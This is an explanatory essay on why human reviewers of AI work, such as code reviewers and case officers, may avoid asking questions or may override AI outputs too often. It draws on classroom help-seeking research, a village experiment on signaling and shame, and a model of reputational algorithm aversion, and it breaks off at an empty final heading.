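# Help-Seeking Avoidance and Whether Human Reviewers Will Challenge AI Outputs

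## What reviewers of AI work do, and what seeking help means

In educational psychology, help-seeking avoidance is when a pupil knows they are stuck but does not ask for help. This is common in classrooms, and psychologists have studied the reasons since the early 1980s. Adults who check AI outputs, such as programmers, doctors, case officers in public agencies and people who rate data for AI companies, now face a similar choice. "Reviewer" here means anyone who must accept, correct, query or reject an AI system's work.

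In a hypothetical case, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, has rewritten an online shop's code for handling failed card payments. A programmer at the company must approve the 400-line change before it goes live. The automated tests pass and the agent's description is clear. She follows most of the code, except for one function that waits a few seconds and then sends a payment again. She cannot see what stops a customer from paying twice.

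The reviewer can approve the change as it stands, or ask a question of the agent or the colleague who wrote the old payment code. She can escalate the change by passing it to someone with more knowledge or authority, here the team that owns payments. She can also override the agent by writing the function herself, or reject the whole change and keep the old code. "Challenge" is the general word for a question, an override or an escalation.

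### Where a doubt can get lost

Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, argued that asking for help is a skill, whereas early research on children had treated it as a sign of dependence that they should outgrow. Building on a model she had published in 1981, she argued that researchers had considered what a learner loses by asking but overlooked what she loses by not asking. She also treated asking as a process with several steps rather than a single yes-or-no decision. Later authors divide the process differently; Makara and Karabenick (2014), in *The Role of Social Goals in Students' Academic Help Seeking and Giving*, list seven steps. Five are enough to describe the programmer's case: she notices a difficulty, judges that she needs help, decides to ask, chooses whom to ask, and uses the answer.

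The reviewer may not notice that she needs help with the resending function. Nelson-Le Gall concluded that children often fail to ask for help because they do not see that the task exceeds what they know. Recognizing this takes some knowledge of the subject, so people who know very little ask less than people who know a fair amount. Professionals also miss problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla software project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved code. That figure is for code review in general, not for AI-written code specifically.

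Confusion is common in code review. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) summarizes research that identified 30 sources of it. Even if the reviewer stops at something confusing, she may still decide that she needs no help, because the tests pass or because a second reviewer knows payments better. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), a study that observed reviewers at work, describes shallow reviews of this kind, in which reviewers understood the code only superficially and relied on the tests and on the expertise of others. One participant trusted the automated tests whenever a change was very large. Another, when he or she couldn't understand application code, would "either make sure that I understand or ask about it".

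A reviewer deciding whether to ask for help may hold back because asking takes time, leaves her owing someone a favor, and may feel like a threat to competence, the belief that asking will show others, or herself, that she lacks ability. To ask, she must also see the problem as hers to solve. Nelson-Le Gall reports a 1982 study by Gumerman in which kindergarteners and first graders often did not ask for help because they thought the adult was responsible for getting the task done. By inference, a reviewer who thinks that correctness is the job of the test suite, or of whoever started the agent, has a similar reason to keep quiet. Help-seeking avoidance in the strict sense happens at this stage, when the reviewer knows she needs help and does not ask for it. A reviewer who did not notice a problem is not avoiding help, although her approval looks the same afterwards.

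Flores, Verchimak and colleagues (2022), in *Factors influencing help seeking and help avoidant behaviors*, interviewed seven undergraduates in physics and the life sciences. Six went to fellow students for help first, choosing people who were close to them, did well in the course or seemed unlikely to judge them. Seven interviews can't establish how common this is, but the preference for helpers who are easy to approach over experts probably carries over to AI review. For a programmer, the easiest helper to approach is the agent, because it is always available. But the agent also wrote the code, so its answer may repeat its mistake. Flores and colleagues define help seeking as asking another person, but a definition that includes asking the AI fits a reviewer's situation better.

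A good answer can still settle a reviewer's doubt before she has checked it. The agent's reply names a safeguard, an identifying number that lets the bank recognize a repeated payment. The reply sounds right, and she approves without looking for the number in the code. In *Consistently inconsistent*, Wosnitza, Labitzke and colleagues (2014) conclude from research on pupils in small groups that those who receive an explanation need to apply it to the task themselves.

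### Kinds of help and reasons for asking

Nelson-Le Gall distinguished two kinds of help by what the asker wants from it, and later researchers linked each kind to the goals people bring to a task. The terms come from classrooms, so applying them to AI review is an inference. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | In a classroom | In AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental help | Help that explains, so that the asker can do the task alone | A pupil asks why dividing by a fraction means turning it upside down. | The programmer asks what prevents a second charge, so that she can check the next such change herself. |
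| Expedient help (also "executive") | Help that supplies the answer and saves the asker the work | A pupil asks her neighbor for the answer to question 7. | The programmer asks a colleague whether the change is safe and approves it on a yes. |
| Avoided help | No request, although the person knows that she needs help | A pupil who is stuck leaves the answer blank and keeps her hand down. | The programmer knows that she does not follow the function and approves it anyway. |
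| Mastery goal | The aim of understanding or improving | A pupil reworks a sum she got right, to see why the method works. | The programmer wants to know how the payment code behaves before she signs off. |
| Performance-avoidance goal | The aim of not looking less able than others | A pupil stays quiet so that the class will not think her slow. | The programmer comments only on naming and layout, so that nobody notices how new she is to payments. |

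Across the studies that Makara and Karabenick review, students with mastery goals see more benefit in asking for help and avoid it less, while those with performance-avoidance goals tend to avoid it more. Goals also vary with the setting. Wosnitza and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Karabenick and Newman, who measured how strongly each student tended to avoid asking for help, then gave pairs of students difficult tasks. Some pairs worked under conditions that stressed mastery and others under conditions that stressed performance, and every pair could ask an outsider for help. The mastery pairs asked more often. Pairs with one strong avoider asked less under the performance conditions, but the conditions made little difference to pairs with two. If staff behave like these students, a manager who changes the stated purpose of review to encourage questions might succeed with some pairs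 of colleagues and fail with others.

Wosnitza and colleagues note that in classes that emphasize not revealing incompetence, students tend either not to ask for help or to ask only for the correct answer, which hides the gap in their knowledge. So a reviewer can ask many questions and still conceal that she does not understand.

Instrumental help is usually better for a pupil, because the goal is to learn. The programmer, however, has to reach a sound decision on this change. Nelson-Le Gall allowed that some problems call for executive help, and a plain yes from someone who knows the payment system thoroughly may protect customers as well as a long explanation would. A plain yes from the agent that wrote the code is worth much less. It is also unclear how sharply people distinguish the two kinds of help when they ask for it. Makara and Karabenick surveyed 794 high-school students and found,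 to their surprise, that those who strongly favored instrumental help tended to favor expedient (executive) help too.

### Questions, overrides and escalations

A reviewer questions an output when she asks for explanation or evidence before accepting or rejecting it, and overrides it when she replaces the AI's answer with her own. Overriding requires no understanding of the output, though people easily mistake it for the more serious form of checking because it changes something. The programmer could delete the resending function because she dislikes it and write one that actually charges customers twice. She could also ask about the safeguard, find it in the code and approve the change as the agent wrote it. A company that counted corrections would consider her vigilant for rewriting the function, but might suspect her of approving changes without checking them if she had asked about the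 safeguard and left the code alone.

A reviewer who asks a colleague a question still makes the decision herself, but when she escalates, she hands it to someone else. Escalating may be the most responsible course open to her, or a way to avoid dealing with a difficult change.

Public records show only part of what code reviewers do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. 61% of the changes had no recorded review, and humans took part in reviewing about 16%. The 61% partly reflects the mix of projects, because in projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, 29% of the AI-written ones went without review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones.

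The larger difference was in what people wrote. In those same projects, 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were commands to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues labeled most of the rest "human review", but that category includes comments like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so it overstates how much people evaluated the changes.

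Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and sorted the opening comments by type. Human reviewers' comments included clarification questions about context, rationale or intent, a type labelled "Understanding", whereas over 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Conversations had 11.8% more rounds when humans reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code.

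The drop from 31% to 17% could reflect avoidance, but it could equally mean that agents' changes are simpler or better described, or that reviewers see no point in asking a program about its intentions. Some questions may also go unrecorded, since *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists off-line discussion among the ways reviewers cope with confusion. Nor does a missing comment prove that nobody read the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that such studies offer little insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes. They count what reviewers wrote, and most stages of help seeking come before that.

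### Why the matter is pressing

A growing share of the work is review. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) describes the prospectus that the AI company Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. The average code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 figure. Anthropic did not define a contribution or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Claude already does part of the code review, but engineers cannot read 45 times as fast as they did in 2024, so their share of the review must depend heavily on where they choose to look and what they choose to ask.

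Anthropic warned in an amended filing that a sharp acceleration of progress could endanger its plans for overseeing and reducing risks, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company added that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build its successors safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

There are four main explanations of how reviewers respond to AI outputs. The first is that reviewers fear looking incompetent, so they don't ask for help they know they need. The second is reputational pressure to override, which leads reviewers to replace the AI's answers too often to show that their own judgment is valuable. The third is that reviewers fail to notice problems, sometimes because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and so have nothing to ask about. The fourth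 is that silence is a reasonable response to rules and liability, because reviewers who see a problem may also see that raising it will hurt them more than letting it pass.

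## The view that reviewers stay silent to avoid looking incompetent

According to the first explanation, the programmer in the payment example approves code she knows she does not understand because asking a question would reveal this to a colleague or manager. She would look incompetent immediately, whereas if she keeps quiet, the mistake may never surface, and if it does, it will affect customers first.

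Evidence for this view comes from studies of help-seeking. The psychologist Butler found that pupils who worried about looking slow were the most likely to cheat when they could have asked for help. In an experiment with adult villagers in southern India, who were playing for a mobile phone, economists more than halved the rate at which they asked for help by changing what a request would reveal. None of these studies involved people reviewing an AI system's work, so applying the findings to reviewers is inference.

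### Pupils who hide what they do not know

Psychologists measure threat to competence by asking people how much they agree with statements about needing help. UC Santa Cruz lists several statements from Stuart Karabenick's 2003 study of large college classes, including "I would not want anyone to find out that I needed help." Others on the list measure avoidance itself, such as guessing instead of asking when something makes no sense. The distinction matters because a person can dread asking for help and still ask.

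In 1997 Allison Ryan and Paul Pintrich surveyed 203 adolescents about their math classes, including the benefits and threats they saw in asking for help. Pupils who doubted their own ability, and so were the most likely to need help, tended to see more threat in asking and avoided it more. A year later Ryan, Margaret Gheen and Carol Midgley found that pupils with little confidence in their schoolwork still avoided asking for help more than confident pupils did, but that the gap was smaller where teachers attended to pupils' social and emotional needs. In *Avoiding Seeking Help in the Classroom*, a 2001 review of their work, Ryan, Pintrich and Midgley discuss pupils' confidence in their social as well as their academic competence, which makes sense if part of the fear is about classmates.

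These are correlations between survey answers. A teacher who attends to pupils' feelings may also teach at a level where weaker pupils get stuck less often, and it is hard to separate the two with a survey.

In *Determinants of Help Seeking*, Butler (1998) first had 1,029 pupils aged 10 to 12 rate possible reasons for not asking for help in math. Some wanted to work things out alone, some wanted to hide poor ability, and some thought that help would not get the work done any faster. Butler then let 272 pupils who had endorsed one of these reasons request help while they worked on math problems.

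The pupils who valued independence asked for help that let them carry on by themselves, and those who cared about finishing asked for help that got the task done. The pupils who wanted to hide poor ability asked for help least and were the most likely to cheat, and this was especially true of boys. Apparently they wanted help but didn't want anyone to see them getting it.

Butler also found that pupils' sense of threat affected how they sought help, but their belief in their own ability did not. This is hard to reconcile with Ryan's surveys, in which confidence mattered a good deal. Perhaps low confidence matters mainly because it makes pupils want to hide what they don't know, and Butler had already grouped her pupils by whether they wanted to. If Butler's result carries over to adults, capable and self-assured reviewers may also conceal gaps in their knowledge, and a company could not solve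 the problem just by hiring better people.

Karabenick (2004) looked at the goals that students thought their class emphasized. He first surveyed 883 college students in six chemistry classes and found that their answers about help fell into two patterns. In one, students intended to ask the teacher for explanations. In the other, feeling threatened went together with planning to avoid help and seeking expedient help, which can hide a gap in understanding just as silence can.

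Karabenick surveyed 852 students in 13 psychology classes and controlled for each student's own goals. Students who thought their class stressed understanding were more willing to ask the teacher for help and avoided help less. Those who thought it stressed not looking worse than others avoided help more, and avoidance was higher overall in classes where students perceived more of this emphasis. This suggests that avoidance depends on the setting as well as the person, though students who already fear asking may also be quicker to see a class as judgmental.

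### What a question costs the person who asks it

The classroom studies treat the fear of looking incompetent as a single fear. In *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, the economists Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019) distinguish two kinds. A pupil may stay quiet because a question would lower the teacher's opinion of him, which they call a signaling concern, or because the teacher's opinion is already low and he would rather not face her, which they call shame. They built a small mathematical model in which the two have different effects.

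In the model, a man is deciding whether to ask an adviser a question. The adviser is unsure how able the man is. If nobody's opinion of him mattered, the man would ask whenever the answer was worth more to him than the time and trouble of getting it.

But the adviser judges his ability by whether he asks. Less able people need this kind of help more often, so asking is evidence of low ability and silence is weak evidence of high ability. The reputation he loses by asking is the difference between what she would think of him if he kept quiet and what she will think if he asks. He may care about her opinion because she could later offer him work, or because he likes people to think well of him.

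A reviewer who asks for help also has to talk with the person he asks, and the lower her opinion of him, the less pleasant the conversation is. The discomfort depends on her opinion at the time, whether his question lowered it or she had thought little of him for years.

In slightly simplified notation, he asks when

V > [R(silent) − R(asks)] + S(asks)

Here V is the value of the answer to him, R is the value he puts on his reputation with the adviser after each choice, and S is the discomfort of dealing with her, given what she will think of him once he has asked.

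Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that by asking, the programmer would gain 5 points from the answer but lose 4 through damage to her reputation and 2 through discomfort. She stays silent, because 5 is less than 6. Now suppose her colleague has worked with her for years and has already formed a firm opinion of her. He would learn nothing new about her from a question, so the 4 drops to zero and she asks. But if his opinion is that she is incompetent, the discomfort may rise from 2 to 7, in which case she stays silent.

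This is why signaling concerns fade as people get to know each other, while shame may not. People have signaling concerns only while a question could still change someone's opinion of their ability, and each exchange makes that opinion harder to change. They can feel shame whenever the other person has a low opinion of them, which can last as long as the two know each other. People with an established reputation for ability have neither problem, so they can ask freely.

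How a question reflects on the asker also depends on who else asks. If able people ask freely, observers learn little about someone from one more question, but if only desperate people ask, asking looks bad and everyone else stays quiet. Chandrasekhar and colleagues show that when people are moderately concerned about what asking signals, the same group can settle into either pattern. A one-off reward for asking might then permanently move a silent group to asking freely. Without signaling concerns, the model has only one outcome, so if shame is the main obstacle, a temporary reward would have no lasting benefit and the norms or feelings would have to change.

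### An experiment in 70 villages

The researchers worked in rural Karnataka, in southern India, where people rely on word of mouth for advice about farming, health and money. They first surveyed 122 villagers. Almost all (95%) heard such information from friends without asking, but only 49% asked friends in the village for it. Most (88%) felt a limit on how often they could approach someone, and in 64% of those cases the reason was not wanting to look weak or uninformed.

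The limit seemed to deprive them of useful help. About 60% said the people they felt comfortable approaching knew nothing relevant that they didn't already know. About 70% said the best person to ask, if they felt no constraint, knew more than they did.

The team ran the experiment in 70 other villages, pairing about 18 askers with about 18 advisers in each. (The paper gives 1,247 once as the number of subjects and once as the number of pairs. The village figures fit pairs.) Everyone took a short test of reasoning with visual patterns. Each asker then learned that two days later they would guess which of two boxes held a prize, either a phone or cash, worth on average more than a day's wage.

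Each clue named the right box 55% of the time. Every asker had between one and five free clues, but could give them up and visit the paired adviser in person instead. The adviser held a voucher for between four and eight clues. The researchers recorded whether the asker made the visit.

The researchers varied two things across villages. In some villages, they randomly chose how many free clues each person got, so nobody could infer a person's ability from their need for more. In others, the number depended on the person's test score, and everyone knew it. The researchers also told some advisers their asker's score at the start, whether or not the asker came to visit, and did not tell the others.

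The main analysis covers people with low scores and few clues, who had the most to gain from a visit. The top left figure in the table is the observed rate, and the others are calculated by applying the estimated effects to it.

| Low scorers with few clues who visited the adviser | Adviser did not know the score | Adviser knew the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decided the number of clues | 20.9% | about 7% |
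| The test score decided the number of clues | about 9% | about 18% |

When clues depended on the score, a visit suggested that the visitor had done badly on the test, and visits fell by 55%. The people compared had the same ability, the same number of clues and the same amount to gain, and differed only in what a visit would reveal about them.

A visit did not reveal very much about whether the asker was a high scorer. In these villages, 12.9% of low scorers and 7.9% of high scorers made the visit, and 53% of all potential askers were high scorers. An adviser who reasoned correctly would lower her estimate of the chance that someone was a high scorer from 53% to 41% if they visited, and raise it to only about 55% if they stayed away. This modest loss of standing with one person was enough to stop more than half of the visits.

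Visits fell by 65% when chance decided the clues but the adviser already knew about the low score. Worry about signaling low ability cannot explain this, because a visit revealed nothing about ability. The researchers attribute the fall to shame.

The two falls come from very different changes in the adviser's opinion, so the 65% doesn't show that shame is the stronger force. A visit lowered her estimate by 12 points, whereas telling her the score removed all doubt. Chandrasekhar and colleagues therefore estimated the weight of each force for the same change in opinion. They put signaling at 0.64 and shame at 0.08, a ratio of about eight to one. The ratio is rough, because the confidence intervals run from 0.02 to 1.59 for signaling and from −0.01 to 0.18 for shame. It also depends on the form the researchers assumed for people's preferences.

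The result in the lower right cell of the table is puzzling. Those advisers knew that their asker had scored badly and, because they knew the rules, that he or she held few clues. Both kinds of inhibition, or at least shame, should have kept visits down, yet visits nearly returned to the starting rate. The researchers suggest that when need is this obvious, staying away looks proud, or even like a slight to a friend. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result and call it tentative. The possibility is still interesting because a manager can make a need obvious much more easily than she can change how people feel about their ability.

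The evidence that people hold back when a question reveals low ability is fairly good, but the evidence for shame as a separate force is weaker. The main comparison uses 452 observations. The 55% fall is statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the 65% fall narrowly misses significance (p = 0.08). The team repeated the 55% comparison with 134 low scorers who stood to gain nearly a day's wage from a visit. The rate fell from 20% to about 11%, close to the first result, but with so few people the drop could be due to chance.

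### Friends and strangers

If signaling concerns fade with acquaintance, they should be weak between friends. The researchers tested the premise of this reasoning with a separate group of 399 villagers, who rated other people's intelligence. The raters were surer about people close to them and changed their minds about them less. After learning that someone had scored well above average, they raised their rating about 35% of the time for a direct friend and about 55% of the time for someone three steps away in the friendship network.

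The team then compared friends with other pairs, and people of the same caste with people of different castes.

| Pair | Visits when a visit revealed nothing and the score was private | Fall when clues depended on the score | Fall when the adviser knew the score | Weight of signaling | Weight of shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 25.9% | 2.9 points | 17.4 points | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Not friends | 18.2% | 13.9 points | 11.4 points | 1.10 | 0.01 |
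| Same caste | 20.1% | 6.0 points | 16.3 points | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Different castes | 18.2% | 15.4 points | 8.4 points | 1.57 | −0.05 |

As the model predicts, people who were not close to the adviser held back when a visit might expose them, while those who were close held back when the adviser already knew.

This evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only the falls of 13.9 and 15.4 points are clearly distinguishable from zero, though the fall of 16.3 points for same-caste pairs is just short of that. The gap between friends and others in the first kind of fall was 11 points, with a standard error of 15. The estimated weights separate the groups more sharply, and the confidence interval for shame excludes zero for friends and for same-caste pairs, but those weights depend on the model's assumptions. It seems likely that strangers inhibit questions through signaling, while the idea that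 friends inhibit them through shame is only a reasonable guess.

### Which reviewers would stay silent, and in front of whom

Everything from here to the discussion of advice seeking is inference from pupils and villagers to people who check AI work.

Whether a question makes a reviewer look incompetent depends on what her colleagues think a competent person would understand. If everyone on the team finds an agent's 400-line changes hard to follow, her colleagues learn little about her ability when she asks about one, as with a visit in the villages where clues were assigned by chance. Asking can suggest that she is less able if the team considers such changes routine, as a visit could in the villages where clues depended on the score.

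Clear explanations may therefore discourage questions. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe a related experiment from 2016, when India abruptly withdrew most of its banknotes and left many people confused about the rules. When it was common knowledge who had been informed, giving information to more people reduced conversation and could even leave people knowing less. Anyone who still had a question after a public explanation looked slow. An AI agent that attaches a summary to every change, for all to read, could put a reviewer in the same position. If she reads that the payment code is safe to resend and doesn't understand why, she may assume that everyone else does and that asking would make her look like the only one who doesn't.

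On this view, the reviewers with the most reason to stay silent would be those whose colleagues have not yet formed an opinion of them, such as new staff, contractors, people who have just moved to an unfamiliar part of the product, and anyone being considered for promotion. A senior engineer with a long record could ask what a function does without anyone thinking less of her. It would be unfortunate if newcomers held back, since they probably have more questions.

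A reviewer known to be weak in some area has little left to hide, but she may still avoid the colleague who once had to explain the same thing to her twice. If the village results for friends carry over, this avoidance would be worst in close teams, where people know each other's weak spots and care about each other's opinions. The result for people whose need was obvious suggests a way to reduce it. When the whole team knows that a reviewer is new to payments and is reviewing a payment change, nobody expects her to manage alone, and staying silent could look stranger than asking.

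Reviewers should worry most about looking incompetent in front of managers, unfamiliar teams and the many readers of a public comment thread. The programmer would rather privately message the person at the next desk than write to the team that owns payments. A case officer who doubts an AI system's finding that a family does not qualify for housing support might likewise ask a friend in the office rather than the legal unit. Both avoid the person who has the answer, much as the villagers felt at ease with people who knew no more than they did. Reviewers would also tend to move the questions they do ask out of public threads.

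In the model, V includes only what the answer is worth to the person asking. A villager who stayed at home lowered his own chance of winning a phone, but when a reviewer lets a mistake through, most of the harm falls on customers, patients or claimants. Unless she feels that harm as her own or expects blame for it, V is small and even mild embarrassment can outweigh it.

Butler's cheating pupils probably have counterparts among reviewers too. One is the reviewer who pastes the change into a second AI system, receives a confident verdict and posts it as her own opinion. Like the pupil, she has obtained help and hidden it. The reviewer who approves work she has not read or understood is a weaker match, because she gets no answer from anywhere and so is closer to guessing than to cheating.

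Consulting a second system can be sensible, and it may catch the double charge. The problem is passing its verdict off as her own. Her colleagues then believe that a person who understands the code has checked it, so they become less careful. If both systems make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to look again. The team also doesn't learn that the function was confusing, which might have led them to rewrite it or pair her with someone who knows payments.

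When reviewers hide their confusion, their colleagues may become more likely to hide theirs. In *Spirals of Shame*, Carbone, Loewenstein and Sunstein (2025) argue that people judge how embarrassing something is partly by how rarely they hear others mention it. Reviewers who never hear a colleague admit to being confused may conclude that they are the only ones, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

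A company could test these predictions by giving reviewers the same outputs and varying only who sees their questions. If reviewers asked no more questions when they could ask privately, or could ask someone with no say over their careers, the fear of looking incompetent would not be what was stopping them.

### Whether the fear is mistaken

Reviewers' fear of looking incompetent may be unfounded. In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015) found that people avoid seeking advice for fear of looking incompetent, but that those who seek it tend to seem more competent. According to Quartz's *Asking for advice at work makes you seem smart, not stupid*, the research consisted of five experiments with about 1,500 participants.

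In Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*, members of the team describe the experiments. In one, 199 students about to answer seven questions from an IQ test could first ask for advice from a partner they believed had already answered them, send the partner a friendly greeting, or send nothing. The researchers paid half of the students for correct answers and the other half according to how competent the partner rated them. Of those paid for correct answers, 73.5% asked for advice, compared with 32.7% of those paid according to their competence rating.

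That result supports the fear explanation about as directly as the village experiment does. The students faced the same test and had the same message available, but most gave up a chance of help when their image was at stake.

A second experiment tested how people judge those who ask them for advice. After completing a brain teaser, 170 students received a message from a computer-simulated partner who would supposedly do it next. All the messages said the partner hoped it had gone well, and some also asked for advice. Students rated the partners who asked as more competent and said they would be more likely to seek advice from them. Later experiments suggested that people felt flattered to be asked and thought better of the person for seeking their advice.

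Brooks and colleagues found that seeking advice raised perceived competence more when the task was difficult than when it was easy. Whether the asker went to an expert also mattered, and people were more impressed when the asker came to them than when the asker went to somebody else. According to Scientific American, asking about a very easy task neither helped nor hurt the asker, but people who were asked about a subject they knew they were bad at thought less of the asker.

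These findings are compatible with those from the villages, where a visit to the adviser really was evidence of a low score, because the requests were different. Someone who asks "Do you have any advice?" has not yet tried the task and has shown no weakness. The villager's visit implied that he had few clues, and where the score decided the number of clues, everyone knew that few clues meant a low score. A reviewer's question can be of either kind. "You wrote the old payment code, is there anything I should watch for?" is a request for advice. A reviewer who says "I don't understand what this function does" is admitting to a gap in knowledge, and the experiments with brain teasers give less reassurance about how that will be received.

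If the programmer asks the colleague who wrote the old payment code a hard question in person, she meets all the conditions and will probably make a better impression than she expects. She meets fewer of them if she asks in a public thread, because her manager and a dozen others may read the question, and they have no reason to feel flattered when she didn't ask them. It could also hurt her to ask the friendliest colleague instead of the best-informed one, if the friendliest knows nothing about payments.

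Some further evidence suggests that people misjudge how others will react. The Scientific American account mentions studies by Frank Flynn and Vanessa Bohns, in which people who had to ask strangers for small favors expected to need about 50% more attempts than they actually needed. It also describes an exercise by Katie Liljenquist and Adam Galinsky in which MBA students acted out a performance review. Those playing junior managers received surprisingly bad reviews, and their bosses found the ones who asked how to improve more likable and more competent than those who did not.

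The advice experiments' finding that asking raises perceived competence would be safer with support from an independent team. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues report in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that in June 2023 Harvard University requested the retraction of four articles co-authored by Francesca Gino, because of concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The advice paper, which she also co-authored, is not one of the four, but the dispute led six of her co-authors, including Schweitzer, to set up a project on the data behind her other papers.

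Even if the finding is right, reviewers may still stay silent, because people act on the reaction they expect, and a mistaken fear keeps them as quiet as a justified one. *Seeking Advice in the Workplace* (Rowsey, 2022) describes a stable aversion to seeking advice at work, commonly caused by the wish to look competent. The finding does matter for choosing a remedy. If team members overestimate how badly others will react to questions, seeing a few questions received well may be enough. If their fear is justified, the team needs psychological safety, the shared belief that nobody will hold a question against them, and that belief has to be accurate.

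Fear of looking incompetent may not be the only reason people avoid asking for help. Fiona Lee, who studied help seeking in organizations in the 1990s and 2000s, argued that people who ask for help also admit that they depend on the person who gives it, and so lose some power or status. A colleague can think a question is intelligent and still feel that the asker owes him something.

In the model of Chandrasekhar and colleagues, a well-established engineer asks questions freely because nobody doubts her ability. Lee's argument complicates this prediction. If status matters separately from ability, she may have more to lose by asking than a newcomer does, particularly when the person who understands the agent's code is ten years her junior. Newcomers would then stay silent because colleagues are still judging them, and some senior reviewers would stay silent because they dislike depending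 on a junior. A company that coached only its new staff to ask questions would miss these senior reviewers, whose approval often matters most.

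## The view that concern for reputation makes reviewers override AI too often

According to the second explanation, reviewers who care about their reputation challenge the AI too much, by overriding it, because contradicting the AI can also make them look competent. If the programmer approves every change the agent sends her, her manager may wonder what he is paying her for. If she rewrites the resending function, he can see that she has contributed something, whether or not the function needed rewriting.

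People often ignore a good algorithm's answers, a habit researchers call algorithm aversion. Most explanations are psychological, such as that people overrate their own judgment or prefer dealing with a human. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) used a mathematical model to show that even people who reason perfectly may ignore a good algorithm if someone is judging their ability. The best evidence comes from two experiments by David Almog of Northwestern University, in which people relied on an AI less when someone could see how much they relied on it. His participants sorted blurred pictures, so we can only infer that people who review code or medical scans would act the same way.

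### Why weak workers do not simply follow the algorithm

In Weitzner's model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely things will happen, such as whether a firm's cash flow will rise or fall. He has some private information, which economists call a signal, and an algorithm makes its own prediction. A high-skill worker's signal is right more often than the algorithm, and a low-skill worker's is right less often. The worker knows his skill level, but his manager does not.

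The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's forecast and, later, what happened. She uses these to estimate how likely the worker is to be high-skill. She wants accurate forecasts, but the worker wants that estimate to be as high as possible because his future pay depends on it.

Without the algorithm, the two aims don't conflict. Both kinds of worker are equally likely to predict a rise or a fall, so the manager can't infer a worker's skill from his forecast alone. She can judge him only by whether he turns out to be right, so he does best by giving his honest opinion.

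With the algorithm, she can also judge him by whether he agreed with it. Suppose low-skill workers are right 60% of the time, the algorithm 75% and high-skill workers 90%, and there are equal numbers of low-skill and high-skill workers. The firm does best if low-skill workers copy the algorithm and high-skill workers use their own judgment. It then gets 82.5% of its forecasts right, the average of 75% and 90%.

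This arrangement can't last. If only high-skill workers ever overrode the algorithm, the manager would take any override as proof of high skill, even one that turned out to be wrong. A low-skill worker who disagreed with the algorithm would then override it to convince her that he was highly skilled.

If low-skill workers always reported their own signals instead, accuracy would fall to 75%, the average of 60% and 90%, which is no better than the firm would do with the algorithm alone. But this arrangement can't last either. When a low-skill worker and the algorithm disagree, the algorithm is right two times out of three. Since an override would no longer prove that he is skilled and would usually make him look wrong, he would rather follow the algorithm.

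The only stable outcome in which the manager can still learn something about skill from forecasts lies between these two. Low-skill workers override just often enough that following and overriding are equally good for their reputation. The figures in the table come from solving Weitzner's equations for these accuracies. The middle columns show the average probability the manager assigns to a low-skill worker being high-skill after that worker disagrees with the algorithm.

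| What the manager expects low-skill workers to do when they disagree with the algorithm | Her estimate if he follows it | Her estimate if he overrides it | Forecasts that are right, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow it | 35% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Always override it | 47% | 33% | 75% |
| Follow it about 34% of the time | 41% | 41% | 77.5% |

The firm could have gained 7.5 points of accuracy over the algorithm alone by employing people alongside it. It gains only 2.5 because low-skill workers override the algorithm to look good.

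The manager can't find these workers by counting overrides, because high-skill and low-skill workers both override the algorithm in about 30% of cases. High-skill workers disagree with it in 30% of cases and always override it when they do. Low-skill workers disagree in 45% of cases and override in about two-thirds of those. However, 75% of the high-skill workers' overrides are right, compared with only 33% of the low-skill workers'.

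Real workers could behave like this without choosing at random. Weitzner points out that the outcome is essentially the same if low-skill workers vary in how good their information is and override when it seems good enough.

The loss can be worse than in the previous example. Weitzner gives a case where low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. Low-skill workers then hardly ever follow the algorithm, and overall accuracy is 58.5%, below the algorithm's own 60%.

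A more accurate algorithm reduces the problem. If the algorithm in the first example were right 85% of the time instead of 75%, low-skill workers would follow it in about 54% of disagreements instead of 34%. This is partly because their overrides would be wrong more often, and partly because high-skill workers would contradict the algorithm less (in 22% of cases instead of 30%), which would make overriding a weaker sign of skill. This suggests that overriding for show should become rarer as AI systems improve. The model doesn't cover an algorithm that is better than every worker, because nobody could then justify trusting his own signal over it.

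Weitzner finds no easy remedy. A firm could hide the algorithm's predictions from the manager, but the people who maintain the algorithm need to see them, and the firm would learn less about who is skilled. It could withhold the predictions until workers have given their own forecasts, but then low-skill workers could not use them. Paying a wage that never depends on performance would remove workers' reason to show off, but it would also attract low-skill workers, and high-skill ones could leave for better offers.

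The problem should be small where people make many decisions, because a manager soon learns how good each of them is. Code reviewers make many decisions, but their managers often don't find out which ones were right. A double charge, for example, may surface months later or never. If managers never learned the outcomes, they could judge reviewers only by how often they override, and a weak reviewer's safest course would be to override about as often as strong reviewers do.

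### An experiment with paid annotators

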